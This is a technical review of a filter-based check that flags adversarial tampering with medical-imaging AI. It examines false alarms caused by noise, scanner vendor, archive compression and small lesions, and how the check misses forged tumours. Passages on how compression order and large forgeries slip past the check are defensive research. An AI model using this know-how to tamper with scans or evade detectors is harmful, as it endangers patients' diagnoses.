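*A Few Large Shifts* measured how far the false alarm rate can move when the threshold stays the same. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that differs from the check, although part of its score compares the network's output before and after a learned change to the image. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, it gave these rates on degraded ones:

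| Change to the clean images | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% |
| Brightness | 5.2% |
| Blur | 6.5% |
| Noise | 35.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% |

Setting a new threshold for each kind of image brought every false alarm rate back to about 5%. Pixelation caused more than twice as many false alarms as noise, which suggests that differences in resolution between scanners could matter as much as differences in noise.

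Another test in the same paper used random noise but kept only the images whose predicted class stayed the same. At noise levels of 4/255 and 8/255, the false alarm rate remained just below 5%, and at 32/255 it reached 17.5%. Faint noise may therefore be a problem mainly for images whose diagnosis is already uncertain.

Some detectors appear to tolerate noise well. The one in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.99 in a test with noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. Its reported precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 3% if half the test images were attacked. However, this result is only weak evidence of how well a check that compares predictions before and after filtering would tolerate noise.

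### What dose and reconstruction do to diagnostic models

Studies of real diagnostic models can show whether changes in scanning are large enough to affect the models' outputs. These studies do not measure disagreement scores, so we can only infer what their results mean for the check.

*Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) tested a model that finds lung nodules on CT. Simulated dose reduction added noise and lowered the model's confidence, mostly for nodules smaller than 6 mm, but rarely made it miss a nodule. In Soliman's earlier paper on the same model, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), simulated dose reduction lowered the share of nodules found by about 4 percentage points, but that study had only 21 cases.

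The loss of confidence could matter more for the check than the missed nodules. When a nodule's score is just above the model's cutoff, a small change can push it below, so low-dose scans with faint nodules would probably cause more false alarms.

More noise can also come with fewer findings. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* (2025) reports that, with one reconstruction method, a nodule program marked about four false nodules at the highest dose and none at the lowest. If noise hides findings from the software, removing it could make them reappear. Findings can also reappear when a filter undoes an attack meant to hide a nodule, so checking whether findings appear or disappear after filtering would not distinguish noise from an attack.

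The reconstruction kernel had a different effect in Soliman's tests, which compared real pairs of soft-kernel and sharp-kernel images made from the same scan. Across 155 nodules, the model's confidence did not change significantly, but the measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, enough to move 5% of the nodules across a size limit that affects follow-up.

A check that compares confidence might therefore be fairly stable across kernels, while one that compares measured sizes might not. But the test included only nodules the model found in both images, so it could not count any that disappeared with one kernel. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (2025) found that the kernel affected how often another program correctly flagged a scan as containing an important nodule, but had no significant effect on how often the program correctly cleared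 a scan.

Soliman's results also suggest that simulated kernels are a poor substitute for real ones. Changing from the soft to the sharp kernel shifted a measure of fine texture about eight times as much in the real images as in the simulated ones. Blur and median filters remove fine texture, so testing the check on simulated images could make it look more stable than it would be in use.

A hospital may not be able to identify such scans from the DICOM file. The field that names the kernel contained "STANDARD" for reconstructions with clearly different noise. Four simple pixel measurements, including noise and sharpness, distinguished reconstructions of real scans with an AUROC of about 0.95. Sorting scans by pixel measurements before choosing a threshold may therefore work better than sorting them by their DICOM labels.

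### What a change of vendor can do

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The program scores each examination from 0 to 100 for suspected cancer. The team looked for the threshold that best balanced finding cancers against flagging healthy women, first for all devices together and then for each device.

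| Device | Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | Best threshold for this device |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 37 |
| GE | 22.7% | 30 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 16 |

Differences between the women do not seem to explain why the program's scores were lower on Philips mammograms. Radiologists recalled slightly more women after Philips mammograms than after the others, and the scores were still about 10 points lower after the team adjusted for age, breast density and other factors. The manufacturer says most of the program's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. At the common threshold, the program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips device.

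These thresholds apply to the diagnosis, not to tampering, but a common threshold for the disagreement score could perform just as unevenly across scanners. On the Philips device, most scores were close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall. If filtering also changed them less, the check would raise fewer false alarms on that device, not more, and could miss more attacks.

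## What happens when scans have already been compressed?

Two scans from the same machine can also get different disagreement scores if an archive has compressed one of them. Compression discards some of the same fine detail that the check's filters remove. Depending on when it happens, compression can erase an attack, make it easier to detect, or leave it in place but hide it from the check.

### How archives compress scans

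Lossless compression makes a file smaller but restores every pixel exactly, so it has no effect on the check. It typically shrinks scans to between a half and a third of their size, according to the European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011). Lossy compression saves more space by discarding detail for good. DICOM files can use several lossy formats:

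- JPEG rounds the strengths of wave patterns within blocks of 8×8 pixels.
- JPEG 2000 does something similar with wavelets, which are short wave patterns of different sizes, and usually treats the whole image at once. It therefore leaves no 8×8 block edges.
- JPEG-LS has a "near-lossless" mode that lets each pixel change by at most a fixed number of grey levels, much like a perturbation budget.
- JPEG XL is a recent addition, introduced in DICOM's *JPEG XL Transfer Syntaxes* (2024). It can also repack existing JPEG files without further loss. In February 2026, AWS (2026) added lossy JPEG XL to its cloud archive for medical images, giving digital pathology slides as an example of its use.

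### When lossy compression is acceptable

US guidance allows lossy compression if the result is still good enough for the clinical task. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging*, which SIIM (2022) lists under June 2022, sets no maximum ratio. It makes a physician responsible for choosing the type and amount of compression and for reviewing that choice periodically. The DICOM standard also sets no maximum, and its scope excludes both the choice of ratio and the question of when lossy compression is clinically acceptable (DICOM, 2026).

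The US Food and Drug Administration does not let hospitals use lossy compression to store, send or interpret digital mammograms, although radiologists may compare a new mammogram with a lossy copy of an old one. The agency does not restrict compression of other scans, but the display must state that the image is lossy and give the approximate compression ratio.

Some national radiology societies have recommended specific compression ratios. The table gives the values the European Society of Radiology collected from guidance published in 2008 and 2009. A value of 10 means the compressed image is a tenth of the original file size.

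| Scan | UK | Germany | Canada, JPEG | Canada, JPEG 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Mammogram | 20 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Head CT | 5 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Lung CT | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| MRI | 5 | 7 | 24 | 24 |

The compression ratio is only a rough guide to how much detail a scan has lost. A noisy scan, or one in which the body fills most of the frame, has more detail to encode, so it loses more at the same ratio. The ratio also depends on how software calculates it, because CT scanners often store 12-bit values in 16-bit slots. A ratio of 10 leaves 1.6 bits per pixel if the software counts all 16 bits, but only 1.2 if it counts just the 12 that carry information.

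These limits are also based on human readers. The American College of Radiology accepts compression if people cannot see the artefacts or if the artefacts are too faint to interfere with interpretation. An adversarial perturbation would pass the same test, so a scan that looks unchanged to a radiologist may still affect a model differently. The European Society of Radiology mentioned preliminary results suggesting that lossy compression could significantly affect computer-aided detection. DICOM's 2024 slides on JPEG XL still listed a potential effect on AI as an issue. Neither source gave a figure for how much accuracy a diagnostic model loses at a given compression ratio.

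### Why the order of events matters

Suppose the check uses JPEG as its filter and rounds the strength of one wave pattern to the nearest multiple of 10. In the original scan the strength is 37, and an attacker lowers it by 4. If the archive used the same JPEG settings, there are five possible histories:

| History of the scan | Strength before filtering | Strength after filtering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
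| Clean, never compressed | 37 | 40 | 3 |
| Clean, compressed | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Tampered with, never compressed | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| Compressed, then tampered with | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| Tampered with, then compressed | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the archive has already compressed a clean scan, filtering it with the same compression settings changes very little. Suppose the archive rounded the strength of one frequency component from 37 to 40. Decompression converts the pixels back to whole grey levels, which might shift the strength to 39.7, but the filter rounds that to 40 again. The filtered copy is almost identical to the scan, so the disagreement score is close to 0.

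Scores near 0 cannot cause false alarms by themselves, but they can distort the threshold. If a hospital sets the threshold using compressed scans from its archive, nearly all the scores will be tiny and the threshold will be very low. Many new, uncompressed scans could then score above it.

Tampering is easiest to detect when it happens after compression. With a compression step of 10, the clean value is already a multiple of 10, so filtering restores it exactly if the attacker moved it by less than 5. At quality 75, the usual JPEG settings for brightness have steps between 5 and 61, so filtering would undo any change smaller than half the step, which is 2.5 to 30.5 depending on the pattern. An attack that shifts every pixel by two grey levels typically changes the strength of each pattern by about 2, so filtering would remove most of it. Clean scans with the same compression history score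 almost 0, which makes the attack stand out.

If the attacker tampers with a scan before the archive compresses it, compression may defeat the attack before the check runs. If the attacker had raised the strength from 37 to 41 instead of lowering it, compression would have turned it into 40, as it does with the 37 in the clean scan. If compression removes enough of the perturbation in this way, the model gives the right diagnosis and the check finds little or no trace of tampering.

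But compression can also enlarge a change. In the table, the attacker lowered the strength by 4, and compression widened the gap between the clean and tampered scans to 10. If the attack still works after compression, filtering the scan with the same compression cannot undo it, because 30 stays at 30. The model gives the wrong diagnosis both before and after filtering, so the disagreement score is close to 0. A median filter or a blur would still alter such a scan, which is another reason to use several kinds of filter.

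Whether tampering happens before or after compression depends on where the attacker intercepts the scans. Someone who intercepts them between the scanner and the PACS, as Mirsky and colleagues did in their hospital test, alters them before the archive compresses them. Tampering happens after compression if the attacker intercepts scans on their way from the PACS to the diagnostic software.

### When the settings do not match

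The zeros in the table are exact only if the check uses the same format, rounding steps and block positions as the archive. If the check rounded to multiples of 15 instead, it would turn an original strength of 37 into 30. But if the archive had already rounded 37 to 40, the check would turn the 40 into 45. The second pass would then change the clean scan and leave it further from the original than a single pass would have.

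The European Society of Radiology warns of the same effect in JPEG 2000. Compressing a scan to a tenth of its original size and then to a twentieth with a different rounding method can give far worse quality than compressing it directly to a twentieth. Hospitals can accidentally recompress scans this way when they move their archives to new systems, which the society expects every three to six years. An old scan may therefore have gone through several rounds of lossy compression.

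Diagnostic software also tends to break the match between the JPEG blocks of the earlier compression and those of the filter, because it shrinks the scan before passing it to the model. If it reduces an X-ray from 2,000 to 224 pixels across, each new pixel spans about 9 old ones, more than the 8-pixel width of a JPEG block. A JPEG filter applied to the model's input then works on new blocks. The earlier compression matters only because it removed fine detail, most of which shrinking would have averaged away anyway. Double compression should therefore have the strongest effect on models that process scans at or near full resolution.

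Compression can also raise the score. A model trained on uncompressed scans may react to block edges or the faint ripples that lossy compression leaves around sharp borders. If these artefacts push the model's prediction on a clean scan towards the wrong diagnosis, a blur that removes them may push it back, as it would after an attack. But compression also smooths away noise, which should make the score less sensitive to blurring. Which effect is stronger will depend on the model and the compression ratio, and nobody seems to have measured the check's scores on the same scans before and after archive compression.

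### How often JPEG changes a prediction

Kalita and Singh measured how often JPEG compression at quality 75 changed the predicted class on clean images. The flip rates are averages over the four convolutional networks from their noise tests. The last column gives the average distance between the original and compressed images, measured over all pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 after the images were enlarged to 224×224 pixels.

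| Images | Original size in pixels | Flip rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 32×32 | 21.7% | 9.3 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 96×96 | 5.1% | 8.5 |
| Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) | 150×150 | 3.2% | 7.5 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal OCT) | 28×28 | 2.3% | 0.6 |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG flipped more predictions than any of the other five filters, probably largely because of image size. The researchers compressed each photograph before enlarging it, so an 8×8 block grew to 56×56 pixels, a quarter of the image's width. Hospital software usually shrinks scans instead, which makes the blocks smaller. The 21.7% flip rate is therefore probably too pessimistic for full-size scans.

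JPEG compression hardly affected the retinal scans, although they were even smaller than the CIFAR-10 photographs. This may be because compression changed the scans about fifteen times less, as the distance column shows. The scans are greyscale, whereas JPEG usually stores colour at half the resolution, which removes much of the detail from a tiny colour photograph. Double compression is an unlikely explanation because, even if the source files were JPEGs, shrinking them to 28×28 pixels would have destroyed the original blocks.

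For these retinal models, JPEG looks like a much safer filter than added noise, which flipped 21.9% of predictions. But the check needs a filter that undoes attacks as well as one that rarely flips predictions on clean scans. The attacks in the study were on CIFAR-10 photographs, so it is unknown whether JPEG would undo an attack on a retinal scan.

### Compression in public datasets

Researchers often test detectors on public image collections, which may differ from the files in a hospital archive. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, whose noise check detected 94.8% of attacks, took their chest X-rays from a collection published by Kermany and colleagues. The usual public download contains JPEG files. The two researchers do not discuss the file format or report how strongly the images were compressed.

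The "clean" X-rays in that test had probably lost some fine detail before they were attacked, which would be the favourable order described above if the filter were JPEG. The study used random noise instead, which does not return rounded values to their old positions. Its networks also normally take small images, so shrinking had probably removed most traces of the compression. The effect on the 94.8% may therefore be small. A detector that uses JPEG, blurring or a median filter benefits more from images that are already smooth, so testing it on uncompressed hospital files would be more important.

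Public files have often gone through other steps that work like filters. Ordinary JPEG files store 8 bits per pixel. Converting a 12-bit scan to 8 bits merges every 16 neighbouring intensity levels into one, unless the software first selects a narrower window of intensities. Many collections also contain resized images. By contrast, the American College of Radiology says that scanners should send images to the archive at full resolution and bit depth.

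Some scanners produce thin CT slices but send only thick ones to the hospital's image archive (PACS). The European Society of Radiology considers this arguably a much more severe loss of data than lossy JPEG 2000 compression. Averaging thin slices also acts as a filter. Combining five into one thick slice reduces independent noise by more than half, so a detection threshold chosen on thick slices could be too low for thin ones.

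### Finding out what happened to a scan

The DICOM header can record some of a scan's compression history. Under DICOM's *Clarify Lossy Image Compression Ratio* (2014), a scan that has undergone lossy compression stays marked as such, even if software later decompresses the file. The header can also list each lossy step in order, with its method and ratio, though the ratio may be an estimate. A hospital could use these fields to set separate thresholds for compressed and uncompressed scans. Exporting a scan as an ordinary JPEG or PNG file normally discards the header, including this record.

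Some archives keep the original scan for the first reading and compress it later, for example after six months. If a hospital suspects tampering and reruns the check a year later, the compressed copy may score differently from the image the software originally read. A low score would not rule out an attack, because compression may have erased the perturbation after it affected the diagnosis.

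## How does the check treat rare diseases and small lesions?

A diagnosis can depend on just a few pixels of a scan. If the filter removes those pixels, the prediction changes and the check flags a correct diagnosis as tampering. The check also misses a wrong diagnosis when the model mistakes a rare disease for something more common both before and after filtering, because the two predictions match.

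### How a filter erases a lesion

Tiny specks of calcium on a mammogram, called calcifications, can be an early sign of breast cancer. Suppose one covers 2×2 pixels and has a brightness of 200, in tissue with a brightness of 100. Any 3×3 window contains at most four of the speck's pixels, so at least five of the window's nine values are 100. A 3×3 median filter therefore sets every pixel to 100, which erases the speck however bright it was.

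The filter removes the corners of a bright 3×3 speck and leaves a cross of five pixels. The window around the central pixel contains nine bright values and the windows around the four side pixels contain six each, but those around the corners contain only four of nine.

Filtering erases larger specks if the software has already shrunk the image. If the mammogram's pixels are 0.1 mm wide, a 2×2-pixel speck is 0.2 mm across at full resolution and 0.8 mm across after the image is shrunk fourfold in each direction.

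Suppose the model's probabilities for "suspicious" and "not suspicious" change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.15, 0.85) when the filter removes the speck. The L1 score is 1.50, which is typical of a successful attack. The pattern also matches an attack in which someone perturbs a healthy scan to create a false finding, which the filter then removes. A hospital that worried only about hidden disease could ignore alarms where a finding disappears, but it would then miss frauds like the unnecessary skin surgery that Finlayson and colleagues imagined.

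Erasing a lesion can also hide real tampering. If an attacker perturbs the mammogram so that the model misses the calcification, the median filter may remove both the perturbation and the calcification. The model then detects no calcification in either copy, and the disagreement score stays low.

Rounding can erase faint lesions, whatever their size. In a CT image with a window from −160 to 240 Hounsfield units, 4-bit rounding produces levels about 27 units apart. If the liver has a value of 117 and a lesion is 20 units darker, at 97, both round to 107 and the lesion disappears. If both values are 10 units lower, the liver still rounds to 107 but the lesion rounds to 80, so the contrast increases from 20 units to 27. Two values 20 units apart round to the same level about a quarter of the time.

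This example assumes a perfectly smooth liver, but real scans are noisy. *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports noise of about 11 units in the liver on standard-dose scans. With that much noise, many liver pixels round up to the next level and many lesion pixels round down, so the average difference stays at about 19 units. With noise of only 3 units, the difference falls to about 7 units. Rounding is therefore most likely to erase a faint lesion when something such as a denoiser or heavy shrinking has already smoothed the image.

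### Nodules that come and go

The closest test of erasure on real scans comes from lung cancer screening. In *Evaluating the impact of deep learning-based image denoising on low-dose CT*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a commercial nodule program on chest scans with a simulated dose of about 10% of normal, then ran it again on copies denoised by seven networks. They were studying image quality rather than tampering, but they compared the program's findings before and after denoising, as the check does.

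The program found all 26 solid nodules in every version. The 15 subsolid nodules were less stable. These are hazier, so the lung tissue behind them remains visible, and they carry a higher overall risk of cancer than solid ones. Going by the results listed for individual nodules, five of the 15 appeared or disappeared with at least one denoiser:

- One nodule that the program found on the low-dose scan survived only one of the seven denoisers.
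- Four nodules that it missed on the low-dose scan appeared after denoising, with one, one, three and five of the denoisers.

Two of those four were nodules the program had missed even on the normal-dose scan. All five would count as disagreements, although nobody had tampered with the scans. The five came from three of the eight patients with subsolid nodules.

Contrast probably explains much of the difference. On the low-dose scans, solid nodules stood out from the surrounding lung by an average of 6.7 times the noise, and subsolid ones by 2.5 times. The sample is small, and these networks change a scan more than a light blur would. But the result suggests that false alarms could be more common for faint nodules, and that filtering may reveal findings as well as erase them.

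### Does denoising make lesions harder to find?

A denoiser can remove real anatomy along with noise. Eulig, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing and analyzing the invariances of low-dose CT image denoising networks*, looked for changes to a scan that did not affect the output of four denoising networks. They trained a second system to generate different low-dose images that should all give the same denoised result. Most of these images differed only in their noise, but some differed in anatomy. A real structure can therefore be present in the original and leave no trace in the filtered copy. The study did not measure how often the lost structure was a lesion.

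An earlier simulation study, *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021), also warned that a network trained to make images look more like a clean reference can damage the information needed to detect a signal. The effect depended on the denoiser, the task and the detector, and a shallow denoiser could even help a simple detection network.

Later measurements do not show a general loss of faint lesions. Sereda and Jha (2026), in *One Step Is Optimal*, inserted artificial lesions into abdominal CT scans and tested how well a mathematical observer could detect them before and after denoising. They measured detectability as $d'$, the gap between the observer's average scores with and without a lesion, divided by the spread of the scores. The table shows the results for networks trained on pairs of low-dose and full-dose scans.

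| Lesion contrast | $d'$ before denoising | Change after denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 40 Hounsfield units | 1.51 | +2.4% |
| 80 Hounsfield units | 3.03 | +1.6% |
| 160 Hounsfield units | 6.06 | −6.6% |

Only the most conspicuous lesions became harder to detect, which is the opposite of what the rounding example would suggest. For networks trained without full-dose scans, the observer's $d'$ fell about 8% at 160 units, from 6.06 to 5.6, and hardly changed at lower contrast. Even the larger drop has little practical effect, because both values correspond to an AUROC above 0.999 if the observer's scores are normally distributed. Unlike a diagnostic model, the observer also knew exactly what the lesion looked like and where it would be.

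Njølstad and colleagues tested radiologists instead. They scanned 44 patients with liver metastases at three doses and produced two versions of each scan, one with a conventional noise-reducing method and one with a deep learning method that left 40% less noise. The table shows how many of the 233 lesions measuring 10 mm or less were found by at least one of two radiologists.

| Dose | Conventional method | Deep learning method |
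|---|---|---|
| Standard | 185 (79%) | 184 (79%) |
| Medium (54% of standard) | 130 (56%) | 128 (55%) |
| Low (36% of standard) | 102 (44%) | 105 (45%) |

The lower doses hid many small lesions, but at a given dose, the stronger denoiser hid or revealed few. Lesions larger than 10 mm were much less affected. Their detection fell from 90% at the standard dose with the conventional method to 87% at the low dose with deep learning. The conventional method also reduces noise, so the study could not compare filtered images with unfiltered ones.

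In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*, 20 readers looked for faint lesions in a phantom, an artificial liver made for testing scanners. At the two lowest doses, a strong deep learning method raised their detection by 10 and 12 percentage points over a basic reconstruction. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, also a phantom study, reported better detection of faint lesions 1 cm across but was inconclusive for smaller ones.

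This helps radiologists but may not help the check, which responds to any change in the prediction. A lesion that becomes visible only after denoising raises the disagreement score just as an erased one does. Radiologists found similar numbers of small lesions in the two versions at the standard dose (185 and 184), but these may not be the same lesions, and every lesion found in only one version would be a disagreement.

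Denoising may also make such disagreements larger. In *Lung lesion detectability on images*, Faist, Gnesin and colleagues (2025) simulated PET scans of 141 lung lesions with decreasing amounts of radioactive tracer. PET shows how much of the tracer each tissue takes up. They warned that a denoiser may suppress small lesions that look like noise. With 1% of the tracer, readers rated 33% of lesions as positive, compared with 66% on the full scans. Denoising did not change the 33%, but it made the readers more certain. Without denoising, they were unsure about 43% of lesions at this level, while with denoising the share they were unsure about stayed roughly constant at all tracer levels. If a diagnostic model reacts in the same way, it could confidently report "no lesion" on a filtered copy that has lost the lesion, which would produce a high disagreement score.

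### Wrong, and stable

So far the problem has been predictions that change too easily. In tests on retinal scans, Kalita and Singh found predictions that did not change easily enough. The models classified the scans as showing a normal retina, drusen, or one of two diseases that distort the retina. Drusen are small deposits under the retina and an early sign of age-related macular degeneration.

One model, a ResNet-18 with features learned from everyday photographs, recognised only 12% of the drusen cases. Its wrong answers on these scans were as stable under filtering as its other predictions. Across all scans, its predicted class stayed the same after an average of 91% of the filters.

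The check would therefore pass most of these scans without an alarm. This would be correct for a tamper detector, because the scans were not tampered with, but the diagnostic errors would go unnoticed. The danger is that a doctor takes the absence of an alarm as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

The check had the same weakness on confident predictions in general. Kalita and Singh tested whether the share of filters that left the predicted class unchanged could identify errors among predictions with a probability of at least 90%, using their models with pretrained convolutional features. The AUROC was 0.508, so stability was no better than guessing.

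### What skewed training data do

Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and normal retinas 47%. A model trained on such data learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. For an image $x$, the ideal prediction follows Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{drusen}\mid x)}{P(\text{normal}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid \text{drusen})}{P(x\mid \text{normal})} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{drusen}}}{\pi_{\text{normal}}}$$

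The first term on the right is the evidence in the image, and $\pi$ is each class's share of the training data. Here the last term is log(0.080/0.472), or about −1.77, so the evidence for drusen has to be almost six times as strong as the evidence for a normal retina before the model scores drusen higher.

Suppose the evidence favours drusen by 3 to 1. If only these two classes are considered, the model still predicts "normal", with a probability of 66%. If blurring then fades the deposits and the evidence drops to 2 to 1, the probability of "normal" rises to 75%. The predicted class stays the same and the L1 score is only 0.17. Losing the signs of a rare disease makes the common class that the model had already predicted more probable, which may help explain why such errors are stable.

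Kalita and Singh corrected for the class shares after training by adding $\log(\pi_{\text{test}}/\pi_{\text{train}})$ to each class's logit, where $\pi_{\text{test}}$ and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ are the class's shares of the test and training images. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes, so the correction added 1.14 to the drusen logit and subtracted 0.64 from the "normal" logit. With this correction, the model in the example would predict drusen with a probability of 75%. Averaged over all the retinal models in this experiment, the share of drusen cases recognised rose from 14% to 53%.

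Another measure is the gap between accuracy and average consistency score. A large negative gap means that many predictions are wrong but stable. Correcting for skewed training data shrank the gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, so the skew explains only part of the problem.

Poor adaptation to retinal images does not seem to explain the rest. Retraining all layers of the ResNet-18 raised drusen recognition from 12% to 33%, but a gap of −0.156 remained. A model trained only on retinal scans had a gap of −0.206.

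To test whether imbalance alone could cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh took CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, and removed most of the bird and cat photographs from the training data. They kept the test set balanced.

| Bird and cat photographs kept | Birds and cats recognised | Filters that left the class unchanged (birds and cats) | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 87% | 86% |
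| 10% | 48% | 81% | 82% |
| 2% | 9% | 82% | 75% |

With 2% of the photographs left, the model misclassified nine out of ten birds and cats, but its predictions for them were almost as stable as before. The gap widened from −0.060 to −0.175, and correcting for the class shares narrowed it to −0.083. This is strong evidence that imbalance can produce stable errors, because the imbalance was the only deliberate change to the training data.

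To apply the same correction, a hospital would need to know how common each disease is among its own patients. When Kalita and Singh instead estimated each disease's share from unlabelled test scans, the gap shrank only to −0.224. The test set was also artificially balanced. In a clinic where 8% of patients have drusen, a correction that assumes 25% would recognise more of them but would also diagnose drusen in more healthy eyes.

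### What an average hides

Both failures can go unnoticed in the overall figures. In a hypothetical example, a hospital checks 10,000 untampered scans, 100 of which (1%) show tiny calcifications. The filter often erases these, so the check flags 40 of the 100. It also flags 460 of the other 9,900 scans, or 4.6%. The overall false alarm rate is 5%, as the hospital intended, but for patients with calcifications it is 40%.

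The overall false alarm rate limits how high the rate can be for a common finding. If the overall rate is $f$ and a share $s$ of the clean scans have the finding, the false alarm rate among those scans is at most $f/s$. With an overall rate of 5%, the limit is 25% for a finding in 20% of scans. If a finding is in 5% of scans or fewer, every clean scan that has it could raise a false alarm without pushing the overall rate above 5%.

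Stable errors can also go unnoticed when a disease is rare. Kalita and Singh tested the fully retrained ResNet-18 on a second set of retinal scans with the same mix of diseases as the training data. The gap on these scans was only −0.021, compared with −0.156 on the balanced test set. Much of this improvement could come from the smaller share of drusen cases, since a model that misses most of them loses little accuracy when they are rare.

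The published detection rates for medical images are averages of this kind. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used retinal photographs covering 46 conditions, but merged all the conditions into "diseased" and gave one detection rate and one false alarm rate for each model and attack. They also merged three types of brain tumour into "tumour". The overall false alarm rate could therefore hide a much higher rate for one of the rarer conditions, just as it could for one of the cameras.

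Merging the diseases into one class also makes the diagnostic task easier. A model that mistakes one retinal disease for another is still scored as correct, although the diagnosis would be wrong in a clinic. Diseased eyes made up 506 of the 640 test images, whereas in a screening programme most eyes would be healthy. The main results also leave out every image that the model misclassified before the attack, so they exclude the rare diseases that it consistently mistook for a healthy eye.

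Separate results for each disease and lesion size would show where false alarms occur, but the retinal test set had only about 11 diseased images per condition, far too few to estimate the rates reliably.

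## Which kinds of tampering does the check miss?

Filtering exposes tampering only if the false diagnosis depends on something the filter removes. A mild filter leaves a forged tumour in place, so the model makes the same wrong diagnosis with and without filtering. The check can also miss adversarial perturbations that are too strong for its filters, or that an adaptive attacker, who knows about the check, has designed to evade it.

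### Forged tumours

CT-GAN, the method Mirsky and colleagues published in 2019, uses two image-generating networks, one trained on lung scans with cancer and the other on healthy ones. Each fills in a small missing block of a scan to fit the surrounding anatomy. The added tumours averaged 14.4 mm across, or about 20 pixels if each pixel is 0.7 mm wide. A 3×3 median filter would barely trim the edge of such a tumour, and a Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ = 1 pixel keeps about 99% of the contrast of stripes 20 pixels wide.

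If the model gives a scan with a forged tumour a 96% probability of cancer, it might give the filtered copy 95%, for an L1 score of 0.02. A real tumour of the same size would score about the same. If the forger removes a tumour instead, both the scan and its filtered copy show healthy lung, and the model predicts no cancer in either.

Nobody seems to have measured disagreement scores on forged scans, but the check would almost certainly miss forged tumours this large. A forged nodule only a few pixels wide could still trigger an alarm, but a real nodule of that size would trigger one just as easily.

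Radiologists did little better. Mirsky and colleagues gave three of them 80 lung scans without mentioning tampering. Thirty scans had added tumours, 30 had all their nodules removed, and 20 were genuine. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with removals. A lung cancer program that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removals. These counts come from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives higher failure rates for the removals, 94% for the radiologists and 100% for the program.

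In a second trial, the radiologists knew about the attack and looked for it in 20 scans, half of them tampered with. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. They also mistook some genuine findings for fakes.

Forgery has become much easier since then. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a study in which 17 radiologists looked at X-rays, some of them generated entirely by ChatGPT rather than altered from real patients' scans. Only seven radiologists noticed the fakes before being told about them. Once told, the group correctly sorted 74.8% of the images in one set and 70% in another. Tordjman, one of the researchers, expects synthetic CT and MRI scans to come next, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The release also recommends adding cryptographic signatures to images when they are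 captured.

### What detectors of forged scans look for

Crude forgeries leave visible traces. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans instead of generating new ones, a radiologist identified all ten, though he or she also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways, had misaligned borders and did not match the noise around them. Detectors from 2026 search for subtler versions of such traces:

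- **Local texture.** Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, divide each CT slice into patches of 64×64 pixels. Their network learns which patches, and then which slices, contain signs of forgery.
- **Fine detail and frequency patterns.** Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, compare each pixel with its neighbours and examine the image's frequency spectrum. Real CT slices have a spectrum that falls off smoothly, while generated ones can have streaks or uneven fine detail.
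- **Anatomy and disease.** Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, trained a model that handles both images and text to mark a suspicious region and then explain its verdict. Besides noise and edges, it considers whether blood vessels are continuous and whether a brain lesion causes the swelling a real one would.

None of these detectors compares diagnoses before and after filtering. The method most similar to the check is Back-in-Time Diffusion, an earlier method that runs one denoising step and measures how much the pixels change. According to Pontorno and colleagues, it detects added tumours well but removed ones poorly, because the filled-in area closely resembles healthy tissue.

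Forgeries are harder to detect when they come from a generator the detector wasn't trained on. Pontorno and colleagues trained their detector on forgeries from one generator at a time and tested it on forgeries from the others. Its AUROC averaged 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, and ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 depending on the pair of generators. Networks that processed the whole scan at once averaged at most 0.73, probably because the forged part is such a small fraction of the scan.

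Li and colleagues trained a detector on images from one generator and tested it on images from ten, where its accuracy averaged 96.0%. Most of the ten create whole slices. Accuracy was lower on the two that only add or remove tumours (89.8% for CT-GAN and 91.1% for Stable Diffusion). The detector's scores still separated these forgeries almost perfectly from genuine slices, so many of the errors came from its fixed cutoff of 0.5. Like the check, the detector needs a threshold that suits the images.

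Chen and colleagues used 30,000 genuine X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, and 60,000 versions in which one of ten image editors had added or removed a lesion. Accuracy was 99.2% when training covered all ten editors. It fell to 93.9% when they left four out of training, although the test still included the other six. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, reached only 69% with written clues.

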